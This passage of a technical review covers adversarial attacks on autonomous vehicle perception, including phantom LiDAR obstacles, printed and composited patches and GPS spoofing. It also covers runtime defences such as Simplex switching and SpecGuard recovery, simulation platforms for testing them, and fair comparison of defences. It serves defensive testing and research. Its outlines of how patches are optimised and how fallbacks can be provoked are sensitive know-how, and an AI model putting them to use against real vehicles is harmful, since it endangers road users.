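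Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl tested both ideas in simulation in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025). They fed false lists of objects, like those that attacks on LiDAR produce, to an emergency brake and a cruise control. On the highway, phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. Requiring an obstacle to persist for three consecutive frames before braking reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. However, 72.6% of the phantoms that had triggered the brake lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so an attacker could probably defeat this rule with a longer-lasting phantom.

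Slowing down helped with the opposite error. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, the car braked 0.6 seconds late on average and crashed in 27.3% of runs. A fallback that reduced speed whenever detections became unstable, without having to identify an attack, lowered the crash rate to 9.4% and added 6.8% to the travel time.

### Switching to a simpler controller

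The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). In a car, it might only brake in a straight line.

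The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety limits, and recoverable if the safe controller can keep the machine safe from there on. A car travelling at 30 mph, 5 metres from a wall, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything. But it needs 15 metres to stop, even braking hard at 6 m/s², so the state isn't recoverable.

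Since the monitor makes a decision only once per time step, it has to add a margin for what could happen before the next one. For a stationary obstacle at distance $D$, it switches when

$$D < \frac{(v+\Delta v)^2}{2a} + (v+\Delta v)\,\Delta t$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $a$ the deceleration, $\Delta t$ the time step and $\Delta v$ the most speed the car could gain in one step. At 30 mph, with steps of 0.05 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the limit is 15.9 metres.

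Traffic is harder to reduce to a formula. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead has the car's computer repeatedly calculate every position the car could reach in the near future. If any of these positions overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach, the safe controller takes over.

Simplex protects against a bad controller, but not automatically against a bad measurement. The Auto-PGD attack on the undefended distance model added about 34 metres to the measured distance at close range, so the measurement would never fall below 15.9 metres and the monitor would never switch. To prevent this, the monitor needs its own sensor, or the alarm has to trigger the switch. The safe controller should also avoid the suspect sensor, for example by braking to a stop, which requires only the wheel speeds.

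*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design, the safe controller then stays in charge permanently. A car with this design would end its journey at the first false alarm. Their version can switch back to the high-performance controller, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows this once the system is safe and stable. But if the monitor switches back too readily, the car may alternate between braking and accelerating. Ganiuly and colleagues observed this in 52.4% of runs in which detections flickered from frame to frame. Requiring several seconds without an alarm before switching back would reduce this alternation.

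### Recovery in SpecGuard

Simplex gives up the task in order to stay safe, whereas attack recovery tries to finish it. *SpecGuard* is a recovery method for drones and ground rovers whose GPS, gyroscope or other motion sensors come under attack. It works in five steps:

1. An existing detector raises an alarm, and a diagnosis program identifies the attacked sensor.
2. The software stops using that sensor but keeps the others.
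3. It estimates the missing values from stored readings taken before the alarm and a model of how the vehicle moves.
4. A neural network, the recovery policy, takes over from the normal controller and chooses the next movement.
5. When the detector indicates that the attack has ended, the normal controller takes over again.

Step 3 assumes that the stored readings are clean. An attack that shifts the GPS position slowly could corrupt them before the detector raises an alarm.

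Dash and colleagues trained the recovery policy by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for obeying the mission's rules. One rule, for example, is to stay more than 5 metres from obstacles. At distances $d$ below 5 metres, the reward is

$$\rho = \frac{2}{1+e^{-k(d-5)}} - 1$$

and above 5 metres it is 1. If the constant $k$ is 1, the reward is −0.46 at 4 metres and −0.91 at 2 metres, so the policy learns that moving away is better even before it satisfies the rule. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the trained policy broke about 25% of the rules even without an attack. With the graded reward, it broke none.

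In the tests, a recovery counted as successful if the vehicle reached its final waypoint to within 5 metres.

| Test | Missions | Successful recoveries | Intended rule violations that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, abrupt attacks | 1,200 | 92.1% | 13.5% |
| Simulation, stealthy attacks | 1,200 | 90.4% | 14.8% |
| Real drone | 20 | 90% | 10% |
| Real rover | 20 | 100% | 5% |

Five earlier methods recovered between 37.5% and 46% of missions under the abrupt attacks. When Dash and colleagues combined the estimate from step 3 with the normal controller instead of the recovery policy, they recovered only 45.8% of missions, because that controller overcompensates under attack. Attacking the GPS and gyroscope together raised the violation rate to 24%.

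On the real rover, a gyroscope attack made the undefended vehicle veer into an obstacle after five seconds. With *SpecGuard*, the rover stayed almost straight throughout the attack. Neither real vehicle crashed when using *SpecGuard*, but zero crashes in 40 missions is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 7% (at 95% confidence). The researchers added the false values in software, so these tests show that the policy can control real vehicles, but not how it responds to real interfering signals.

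Other recovery methods have less evidence from hardware. *ARMOR* (2025), a learned drone controller, completed an average of 88% of missions under five types of attack, without a crash. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) estimates how reliable each alert is before recovering. It did better than existing estimators, but only in an extended version of CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart.

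All this helps less against a printed patch. A vehicle's past motion is a good guide to its current position, but it contains no information about a pedestrian the camera has never detected. *SpecGuard*'s threat model excludes attacks on LiDAR and projections aimed at cameras. A car facing those attacks needs another way to perceive its surroundings.

### Emergency braking and the driver

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, tested whether existing safety features can provide this protection. They attacked the cruise control in OpenPilot, the driver-assistance system that includes the Supercombo distance model, in closed loop in CARLA. As the car approached a slower vehicle at 60 mph, the attack made that vehicle seem farther away. It edited the camera images in software rather than physically changing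 the scene, and it did so at the most dangerous moments, so it was stronger than a printed patch would be.

The simulation included limits on acceleration, a collision warning, automatic emergency braking and a driver who braked 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible anomaly. Without these interventions, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs.

When emergency braking used its own camera, which the attack did not affect, it activated in every run but prevented only 51.3% of collisions. In the other runs it activated too late, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues attribute to the gradual change in the car's motion. When emergency braking shared the attacked camera or was switched off, the remaining interventions prevented 17.4% of collisions.

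The driver did much better against a cruder attack. That attack caused 534 collisions without interventions and none with them, even with emergency braking switched off, because the patch was visible enough for the simulated driver to notice. However, the simulated driver noticed anomalies within 10 milliseconds, which is optimistic for someone who has been relying on cruise control for a long time.

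Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested a newer version of OpenPilot in another simulator, MetaDrive. They imitated patches on the vehicle ahead and on the road by adding errors to the model's predictions of distance and road curvature. The car drove at 50 mph in six scenarios, with 120 runs per type of attack. Without interventions, every run ended in an accident.

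| Intervention | Accidents prevented, distance attack | Accidents prevented, steering attack | Accidents prevented, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking, attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and independent braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |
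| Learned backup controller | 33% | 40% | 23% |

An independent sensor made the largest difference against the distance attack, but the 100% score may be partly due to a rule that brakes very early. Under the published formula, a car at 50 mph behind one at 30 mph starts braking hard when the gap is about 53 metres. With the threshold Ganiuly and colleagues used, 1.2 seconds before a collision, it would start at 11 metres. The two OpenPilot studies also used different speeds, attacks and simulators, so it is unclear why the results were 100% in one and 51% in the other.

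Against the steering attack, the driver often reacted too late. When the driver's reaction time was cut from 2.5 seconds to one, the share of these accidents that the driver alone prevented rose from 48% to 77.5%. The learned backup controller, which had clean sensor data, prevented nearly all forward collisions in the distance attack, but in 66% of runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

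Safety features can also interfere with each other. Under the combined attack, the driver's success rate was 69% alone and 52% with emergency braking and command limits. Chen, Xiao and colleagues blame emergency braking, which overrode the driver. Their results suggest a different cause, because adding only the command limits reduced the success rate to 38%, and adding independent braking then raised it to 52%. Either way, designers should test interventions together as well as separately.

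The percentages also include accidents that the attack may not have caused. Without an attack or any interventions, OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs, mostly when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly.

### Provoking the fallback

An attacker who wants to block a road can trigger the fallback on purpose. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) showed that an attacker can also exploit a car's caution without triggering an alarm. In simulation, cardboard boxes beside the lane made a car running Autoware stop about 10 metres in front of them and stay there, although the lane was clear.

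*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed that an attacker can make a real car stop. Mirrors beside a junction reflected laser pulses so that the car's LiDAR registered a false obstacle in its path. The car, which was running Autoware and travelling at 8 km/h, stopped as its software required. In the CARLA simulator, a similar false obstacle made a car brake from 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it.

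Harder fallback braking increases the risk of a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, one behind the other, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 m/s². If the first car also brakes at 7 m/s², the second needs a gap of about 20 metres to avoid hitting it. If the first car brakes at a comfortable 3.4 m/s², the gap needed is about 7 metres. A designer could therefore make the car brake hard only when a second, independent sensor confirms the obstacle, and brake gently after an unexplained alarm. The car would then need a longer distance to stop when the obstacle is real and the second sensor misses it.

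After a stop, the car also needs a way to continue. It could move forward at walking pace while its other sensors check the road, or ask a remote operator for help. If it only waits for the alarm to end, a poster that triggers the detector could keep it there all day. The test should include an attacker who only wants to trigger the fallback, and should set separate limits on how hard the car may brake and how long it may stand still.

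## Building the simulated test

To measure how hard a car brakes after an alarm, or how long a suspicious poster keeps it stopped, a tester needs a simulation in which the defence can change the car's movement. The simulation must include a road, the driving software, an attack, a defence and a way to measure the results. PASS, the platform used in the 2022 stop-sign study, is a good guide to how these parts fit together, although it is now difficult to run.

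### The six modules of PASS

Shen and colleagues divide the platform into six modules.

| Module | What it does | In a stop-sign test |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking | Detector, tracker, planner and controller |
| Simulated vehicle and world | Moves the car and produces its sensor data | A straight road, a junction and a sign |
| Bridge | Carries sensor data one way and driving commands the other | Passes on each camera image |
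| Attack plug-ins | Add a perturbation | Put the altered sign at the junction |
| Defence plug-ins | Add or replace a protective component | Insert a consistency check |
| Metrics | Record measurements and calculate the results | Check whether the car crosses the stop line |

The driving system can be either a chain of replaceable components, which the tester selects in a short configuration file, or a complete system such as Apollo or Autoware. The chain is better for learning why a defence works, because the tester can run the same attack with and without the tracker. A complete system is closer to a real car, but its many built-in filters and rules make it harder to tell what stopped the attack.

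A second file describes the scenario: the road, the car's starting position and sensors, and the other road users. Another team can then repeat the test exactly. Hu, Shen and colleagues report in *PASS* that their prototype had 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios.

The attack and defence plug-ins use three interfaces. A physical-world interface loads flat or three-dimensional objects anywhere in the scene. A sensor interface changes or checks the data passing through the bridge. The third, which Shen and colleagues call the cyber-layer interface because software attacks can use it, adds or replaces components inside the driving system. Defenders need it just as much, for example to swap in a retrained detector.

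Hu and colleagues used the prototype in two public hacking competitions, in 2020 and 2021. In one challenge, teams tried to make a simulated car hit a truck by designing a patch for the truck's side. One patch hid the truck from the detector more than 60% of the time, but the car still avoided the truck because the tracker kept following it between detections. Only a few patches caused a collision.

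### One defended run, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to evaluate a check that combines earlier frames with LiDAR. The check raises an alarm if the detector loses a stop sign it has already found but the LiDAR still measures a flat plate in the same place. The car approaches the sign at 30 mph and processes 20 images a second.

1. The simulator loads the scenario, and the physical-world interface places the altered sign at the junction.
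2. The simulator renders a camera image and calculates the LiDAR points for the same moment.
3. The bridge passes both to the driving system. It changes nothing, because the printed pattern is already in the image. An attack on the sensor itself, such as false LiDAR points, would enter here.
4. The detector searches the image for a sign, and the tracker updates its record.
5. The check, which the tester has inserted between the tracker and the planner, compares the record with the LiDAR points. If they disagree, it sends the planner an alarm and the sign's last known position.
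6. The planner treats the sign as still present, and the controller calculates how hard to brake.
7. The bridge returns the command. The simulator moves the car forward by one step, about 67 centimetres at this speed, and renders the next image.
8. The metrics module reads the car's true position from the simulator and records whether the front of the car has crossed the line.

The last step should never rely on the car's own estimate of its position. If an attack shifts that estimate by two metres, the car may stop two metres too late while the estimate still shows it stopping in the right place.

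Where a defence belongs depends on the data it needs. Image cleaning belongs in the bridge or directly before the detector. A check on labels or tracks has to come after the tracker, and a fallback needs access to the planner or the controller. If an attack and a defence both operate in the bridge, the attack has to run first. Otherwise it reaches the driving system unfiltered and the defence appears useless.

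Timing can distort the result in the other direction. Many simulators can pause the world until the driving software has finished its calculation. This makes runs repeatable, but it makes slow defences look instantaneous. PatchCleanser with 36 masks, for example, needs 672 milliseconds per image. The camera would deliver 13 more images in that time, but in a paused simulation the car wouldn't move. The tester should measure how long the defence takes on the car's own computer, delay its output by that time and drop the images it would have missed.

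The tester may also have to write some of the metrics. The design of PASS includes metrics for lane departures and trip delays, but Shen and colleagues had implemented only the checks for collisions and stop signs. Counting needless stops requires long drives without an attack, so running several copies of the simulator at once can help.

A timed log of every miss, alarm and brake command is also useful. If the car stops before the line without the check raising an alarm, the tracker or the brakes probably kept it from crossing, and the run provides little evidence about the defence.

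### The loss of SVL

PASS used SVL, a simulator from the electronics company LG, to provide the world and the vehicle. LG suspended development on 1 January 2022, two months before Shen and colleagues published their survey. The last release needs an LG web service to download maps and vehicles and to start a simulation, and LG promised to keep that service running only until 30 June 2022.

The simulator's source code remains public for non-commercial use, and users had made more than 500 copies of the project by the time LG stopped work on it. But LG did not release the web service's code. Volunteers started a local replacement called *SORA SVL*, which they describe as a draft on its project page. A new project would have to do a lot of repair work before its first test.

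Access to PASS is also limited. As of November 2025, Shen and colleagues offered the code to invited collaborators and asked others to request access by email. But the research group's GitHub account, ASGuard-UCI, lists a public repository named "pass-2022", so at least part of the code may be open.

Because PASS is modular, a developer should be able to move it to another simulator. The detector, tracker and planner could stay largely as they are, but the developer would need a new bridge, new scenario files and a new way to load altered objects. Lighting and vehicle behaviour would also differ, so the developer would have to repeat the undefended runs before comparing any defence with the 2022 results.

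### Platforms built on CARLA

Later platforms mostly use CARLA. *CARLA-GEAR*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, is a tool that generates sets of test images for four tasks: labelling every pixel, finding objects in one image, finding them in three dimensions with a stereo camera, and estimating depth from one image. It places a patch on a roadside billboard or the back of a truck, then puts the camera at many positions around it, with random traffic. The simulator also provides the correct answers, such as the true distance of every pixel.

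The tool's best feature is that it can produce controls for each situation, with the same 50 images rendered with an optimised patch, a random patch and no patch. It starts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the traffic and camera positions are identical. If a defence also raises an alarm for the random patch, it probably reacts to any colourful poster. Comparing the damage done by the optimised and random patches shows how much of it comes from the optimisation.

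Nesti and colleagues compared several defences in ten such situations. Three methods for detecting patches worked well in most of them, but all three did poorly on two of the billboards and on the truck. Where a patch had little effect on the model, masking it sometimes made the output worse than leaving it alone. Testing a defence on only one or two scenes could therefore easily produce a misleading score.

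The simulated images also differ visibly from real photographs, so Nesti and colleagues used 100 CARLA images to readjust three of their networks, which improved performance in the simulator. This correction is sensible, but it makes the tested networks slightly different from those a developer would install in a car. The standard score for object detection also missed much of the patches' effect, even when the errors were obvious in the images. Nesti and colleagues suspect that the simulator's labels are too detailed, and they call for metrics designed to measure the effect of such patches.

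*CARLA-GEAR* is an open-loop tool because no car responds to the model's output. Many other studies use CARLA in this way, so the use of a driving simulator does not show that a study tested driving. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* report how detectors perform on fixed sets of CARLA images. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, put patches on simulated trucks, sampled images from several viewpoints and fed them to a detector.

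The loop may be open even when the car is moving. *AVATAR*, a tool from 2024, loads a detector and a patch into CARLA and displays the results while the simulation runs. Sharma and Narayan's *CART* provides 4,500 images for use with AVATAR, collected while CARLA's autopilot was driving. The autopilot gets road information directly from the simulator, so it isn't affected when the detector misses a sign. To check whether a loop is closed, a tester can switch the detector off. If the car still stops at every sign, the detector isn't controlling it.

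In *Demo*, Lan, Choong and colleagues present CARLA-A3, a 2024 toolkit for altered traffic signs. It generates a pattern, puts it on a sign, sets the weather and scores an object detector. To demonstrate it, they compared patches from four attack methods in the same scene, then repeated a scene in different weather with clean and altered stop signs. They left defences and other sensors for future work.

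*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the most ambitious of these platforms, has three layers. The top layer contains the attacks and the test controls, the middle layer runs CARLA, and the bottom layer sends the simulated commands to physical vehicles. The platform includes 23 digital attacks, which change the sensor data directly, and 10 physical attacks, which put patterns on objects. The systems it tests range from single detectors to driving programs that use language models.

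The same test can move from software to hardware in stages. A software-in-the-loop test runs entirely on ordinary computers. A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the car's real computer with a simulated scene, which shows whether a defence is fast enough. A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses a real vehicle in a scene that is still at least partly simulated. Liu and colleagues list two small laboratory robots and several commercial cars, including Teslas. But developers can rarely insert a new defence into a commercial car's closed software, so these cars are mainly useful for testing the protection they already have.

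MetAdv also makes the traffic more dangerous. A language model chooses a road user whose behaviour could threaten the car, and the platform then adds other vehicles on risky paths. This helps testers find weaknesses, but it makes a patch harder to test. If the car crashes when a patch and a reckless driver appear together, the tester needs a run with only the patch and another with only the reckless driver to find the cause.

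People can also take part, either in a driving cockpit or in a real car. The platform records when the driver takes over and can also measure eye movements and brain activity. The recorded takeover times could replace the assumption that drivers brake exactly 2.5 seconds after a warning. However, the paper describes the system only briefly and gives neither measurements nor an interface for defences.

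| Platform | Simulator | Attacks | Defence interface | Loop | Real hardware | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS (2022) | SVL, discontinued | Altered objects, sensor data and software | In the bridge and the driving system | Closed | Two full-size vehicles | On request, possibly partly public |
| CARLA-GEAR (2024) | CARLA 0.9.13 | Flat patches on billboards and a truck | Defences run on the saved images | Open | None | Public, MIT licence |
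| CARLA-A3 (2024) | CARLA | Altered traffic signs | Planned | Detector only | None | Video only |
| MetAdv (2025) | CARLA 0.9.15 | 23 digital, 10 physical | None described | Closed | Computers, small robots and commercial cars | Video only |

PASS has the most suitable structure for testing a defence, CARLA-GEAR is the easiest to obtain, and MetAdv has the widest range of attacks and hardware. None of them has all three advantages. A team starting now will probably have to write its own bridge between CARLA and a driving program, and can borrow the modules from PASS and the matched controls from CARLA-GEAR. It should also record the exact CARLA version, since a change in lighting or road surfaces between versions could alter a patch's effect.

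### Putting the pattern into the picture

The most direct way to add a patch is to import it as a texture, the image that a graphics engine wraps around an object's surface. The engine then renders the patch like everything else in the scene, so it looks smaller at a distance, darkens in the shade and is hidden when a van passes in front of it. Each camera on the car captures the same patch from its own position, which matters for stereo vision and for checks between overlapping cameras.

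The way the rendering engine draws distant patches can affect the test results. The billboard patches in *CARLA-GEAR* measure 3.7 by 7.4 metres and have 150 by 300 pixels, so each patch pixel is about 2.5 centimetres wide. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch pixel fills one camera pixel at 25 metres. At 50 metres, each camera pixel covers four patch pixels, and the engine must average them. A poor averaging method makes fine patterns flicker as the car moves, which a real camera might not show. The flicker could trigger a check that compares frames, making the check look more effective than it is.

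A graphics engine usually cannot calculate how a small change to the texture would change the model's output. The tester needs this information to optimise a patch, whether against the model alone or against the model and its defence together. Nesti and colleagues therefore first collect images without a patch and optimise the patch by projecting it digitally onto the billboard in those images. They then import the finished patch into CARLA and test it there.

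The first stage is a form of image compositing, which places a pattern on existing images. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, used it for coloured rectangles painted on a road. For a single rectangle, each pixel of the new image is

$$I = (1-V)\,B + V\,(Cx + b)$$

$B$ is the pixel in the recorded image, and $V$ is the share of that pixel the rectangle covers, from 0 to 1. $x$ is the colour of the paint, and $C$ and $b$ describe how the light and camera change that colour in this frame. A separate calculation for each frame maps the flat road onto the image, so that the rectangle has the right perspective.

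If the paint has a value of 200 in one colour channel, with $C = 0.6$ and $b = 15$, it appears as $0.6 \times 200 + 15 = 135$. Where the edge of the rectangle covers half of a pixel and the road has a value of 90, the pixel's value is 112.5. The calculation is simple enough for the computer to trace any change in the steering back to the rectangle's colour and shape.

Compositing is limited because the recording fixes the car's path, as in any open-loop test. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by recording three drives with slightly different steering and optimising the pattern for all of them. They then tested the finished pattern in closed-loop CARLA on 40 stretches of road, with ten runs each for the drives with traffic. Their method needed far fewer simulated drives than an earlier one, which needed 1,000 to find a pattern, and it usually had a stronger effect. Compositing is therefore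 a good way to prepare an attack if the final test is closed-loop.

The formula also assumes a flat surface and one colour correction for the whole frame, so it cannot reproduce a bright reflection in one corner of a sign or the shadow of a branch across it. A differentiable renderer handles curved surfaces better. It draws a three-dimensional object and can calculate how each image pixel depends on each point of the object's texture. This makes it suitable for camouflage that covers a whole car, but such renderers often have much simpler lighting than a graphics engine.

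MetAdv combines the two by using a differentiable renderer to draw the object with its pattern and CARLA's own renderer to draw the background. In the formula above, $V$ becomes the outline of the object. The pattern remains easy to optimise, and the rest of the scene keeps its usual appearance. However, the object may be slightly too bright for its surroundings, cast no shadow, or have an unnaturally sharp edge.

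Such flaws matter more for defences than for attacks. An alarm trained on composite images with a patch and ordinary images without one may learn to recognise the sharp edge and score 100% without learning anything about attacks. To rule this out, the tester can pass harmless patterns through the same two renderers and check that the alarm does not go off.

### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

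A simulated town looks different from a real street even when the patch is reproduced perfectly. Neural rendering avoids much of this difference by reconstructing the scene from photographs or recordings of a real drive. In one version, a neural network learns the colour and density at every point in space. To render an image, the computer follows a line from each camera pixel into the scene and combines the colours and densities along it.

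Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of small, soft-edged, translucent blobs. The computer adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and opacities until the rendered images match the recordings. For each pixel it then blends the blobs from front to back:

$$I = \sum_{i} c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past all the blobs in front of blob $i$. Suppose the first blob has a colour value of 200 and an opacity of 0.6, the second has 100 and 0.5, and the opaque background has a colour value of 50. The first contributes $200 \times 0.6 = 120$, the second $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 20$, and the background $50 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 10$, for a total of 150.

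This is the blending rule from compositing, repeated for many layers. It is just as easy to differentiate, so a tester can optimise a patch directly in the reconstructed scene. Unlike in compositing, the camera can leave the recorded path, so the tester can run closed-loop tests in a scene that looks like a real street.

But the reconstruction is reliable only near where the original camera has been. If a car has recorded one lane, images from half a metre to the side may be excellent, while those from the opposite lane show smeared or missing surfaces. A successful attack may push the car into these poorly reconstructed areas. The poor images, rather than the patch, could then cause a crash or trigger a defence's alarm. The tester should drive the same off-centre paths without a patch and discard areas where the undefended model already fails.

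Lighting is a second problem, because a basic reconstruction stores colours as they appeared during the recording, including shadows. The brightness of a new patch has to come from a separate estimate, and changing the scene from noon to sunset requires additional modelling. Moving cars and pedestrians also need their own reconstructions, or they leave blurred trails.

| Method | Modelled well | Weak or missing |
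|---|---|---|
| Imported texture | Perspective, shade, objects in front of the patch, several cameras | Realistic surroundings, direct optimisation |
| Image compositing | Recorded background, perspective on flat surfaces, general colour shift | Curved surfaces, local shadows and reflections, other paths |
| Differentiable renderer | Curved surfaces, direct optimisation | Complex light, surroundings |
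| Two renderers combined | Curved surfaces, optimisation, simulated background | Matching light, shadows and edges |
| Reconstructed scene | Appearance of a real street, small changes of path | Distant viewpoints, new light, moving objects |

### Printing, exposure and blur

All five methods produce an image of the scene, but a real image also depends on the printer and the camera. Both can weaken a patch, so a simulation that omits their effects usually makes the attack too strong. It can also favour a defence that relies on sharp edges or vivid colours.

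To account for the printer's colour shifts, a tester can print a chart of known colours, photograph it and fit $C$ and $b$ from the compositing formula to the results. The tester then uses the corrected colours as the texture in the simulator. This takes little effort, but the correction applies only to that printer, paper and camera.

Glare depends on the surface. Matt paper scatters light in all directions, whereas a laminated poster can reflect enough sunlight to turn part of the pattern white. Road signs have a coating that sends headlight beams back towards the car, so a paper patch on a sign may look right by day but much darker than the rest of the sign at night. A simulator cannot reproduce this difference if it gives the patch and the sign the same material.

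Exposure matters when a car drives out of a tunnel or towards a low sun. Suppose two neighbouring areas of a patch have brightness values of 150 and 200 on a linear scale that ends at 255. If the camera's exposure is twice as long as it should be, the values become 300 and 400, and the camera records both as 255, so the contrast between them is lost. A simulation with a fixed, ideal exposure would preserve that contrast, and the patch would keep working.

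Motion blur can be estimated from the geometry. If an object stands a distance $X$ to the side of the camera's path and a distance $Z$ ahead, its image moves during an exposure of length $t$ by about

$$\frac{f\,X\,v\,t}{Z^2}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $v$ is the speed. For a sign 3 metres to the side, a speed of 30 mph, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the blur is 4 pixels at a distance of 10 metres but less than half a pixel at 30 metres. A 2.5-centimetre detail is 2.5 pixels wide at 10 metres, so the blur would largely erase it. In bright sun, with an exposure of 1 millisecond, it would survive.

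A robot arm moves more slowly, but its camera is much closer to the scene. If the hand moves sideways at half a metre per second, 30 centimetres above a table, a camera with a 600-pixel focal length and the same 10-millisecond exposure blurs the image by 10 pixels. A patch may therefore work only while the hand is nearly still.

### Simulated LiDAR and other sensors

A simple LiDAR model traces straight lines and records the distance to the first surface each one hits. But a real sensor emits infrared pulses, and some surfaces reflect too little of that light back for it to measure. Water and dirt weaken the signal further. A sign that gives 25 points in the simulator might give far fewer on a wet road.

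Perfect simulated sensors make a consistency check look better than it is. Suppose the camera and radar distances differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in the simulator. The tester sets the alarm limit at three standard deviations, or 1.5 metres. If the true standard deviation on the road is 2 metres, as in the earlier example, about 45% of ordinary readings will exceed the limit. The tester should measure the noise in recordings from the real sensors and add it to the simulated data, including errors that last for several frames.

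Simulations usually represent attacks on the sensor itself by editing its data. In the models that Shen and colleagues describe, for example, a laser becomes a limited number of extra LiDAR points, and a false satellite signal becomes a false position. The quality of the scenery matters little for these attacks, but the edited data must stay within what the attacker's equipment can do. If a real laser can add 60 points in one direction, a simulated attack that adds 500 points all around the car will give the wrong result for any defence.

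The physical experiment therefore has to come before the simulation. For example, researchers measure how many points a laser can add at different distances, and the simulator then repeats that effect in many traffic situations. Shen and colleagues note that earlier studies generally based their models on such experiments or on published results. They encourage researchers to share the code; only one of the 12 sensor-attack papers they examined from security conferences had released any.

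### Choosing a platform

The type of attack and the machine narrow the choice considerably:

- **A printed patch against a vision model.** CARLA-GEAR is the best starting point for comparing several defences quickly, because it is public and includes matched images with random patches and without patches. It cannot show whether the car would crash.
- **A printed patch against a driving car.** The tester needs closed-loop CARLA with a complete driving program, and should import the patch as a texture. Compositing can speed up the search for a strong patch beforehand.
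- **A pattern on a curved object, such as a whole car or a shirt.** This calls for a differentiable renderer, either alone or combined with CARLA as in MetAdv. Harmless patterns should go through the same process.
- **False laser points, radio signals or sound.** An interface in the bridge is essential, along with measurements from a real attack. Photorealistic scenery adds little.
- **A defence that compares sensors.** The simulator has to produce all the sensor data from one scene at the same moment, with realistic noise. Editing only the camera images is acceptable for a printed pattern but not for an object with an unusual shape, which also changes the LiDAR points.
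- **A slow defence or a handover to the driver.** The first needs the car's real computer in the loop, and the second needs a person in a driving cockpit. MetAdv supports both in principle.
- **A robot arm or a drone.** Driving simulators don't model a gripper's contact with a cup or the flight of a drone, so these machines need simulators of their own. The division into six modules still applies, with dropped objects or missed landing points in place of stop-line violations.

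Before committing to any of these, a tester can try three short runs. In the first, the car drives without an attack or a defence and should complete the route. In the second, the tester removes the stop sign from the camera image, and the car should drive through the junction without stopping. In the third, a perfect defence restores the sign, and the car should stop again. If the car still stops in the second run, something other than the camera is stopping it, and patch tests on that platform can't show whether a defence works.

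## Comparing defences fairly, including against an attacker who knows them

Suppose a developer has a working simulation of the stop-sign car and wants to choose between two defences, one that masks patches and one that checks the camera against LiDAR. If the masking defence runs at noon on a dry road and the LiDAR check at sunrise in the rain, the weather may explain any difference between them. The developer should therefore run the car with each defence, and again without any, on the same routes, at the same speeds, in the same weather and with the same traffic, random seeds and patches. Each version needs runs under several conditions:

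| Condition | Undefended car | Defended car |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | Can the car do the task at all? | Does the defence reduce clean performance? |
| Harmless patch, such as random colours or an ordinary poster | Does any conspicuous object mislead the car? | Does the defence react to any conspicuous object? |
| Existing attack | Is there a failure to prevent? | Does the defence prevent it? |
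| Adaptive attack, designed to defeat this defence | Not applicable | Does the defence still work when the attacker knows about it? |

The undefended runs keep a defence from getting credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. In the stop-sign study by Shen and colleagues, two of the three attacks never caused a violation, so even a useless defence would have scored 100% against them. Runs without an attack are also needed, to show which errors the attack caused. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested an attack in which another car sends false data. It counted needless braking only on the 12 simulated roads where the car drove without braking when there was no attack, and the attack caused braking on 9 of them.

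Clean performance, attacked performance and delay belong in one table, because a defence can improve one at the expense of another. The results below are invented:

| Version | Needless stops per 1,000 km, no attack | Violations, existing patches | Violations, adaptive patches | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.5 | 60% | – | 0 ms |
| Defence A | 0.6 | 5% | 45% | 8 ms |
| Defence B | 4 | 15% | 20% | 60 ms |

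Defence A looks better against existing patches, but it gives little protection against an attacker who knows it. Defence B protects better against such an attacker, but it would fail the example specification on both delay and needless stops. Ranking the defences by any single column would hide these trade-offs.

### How many runs are enough

A car that commits no violations in a test may still commit some on the road. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of no violations in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

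$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a violation | Highest compatible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
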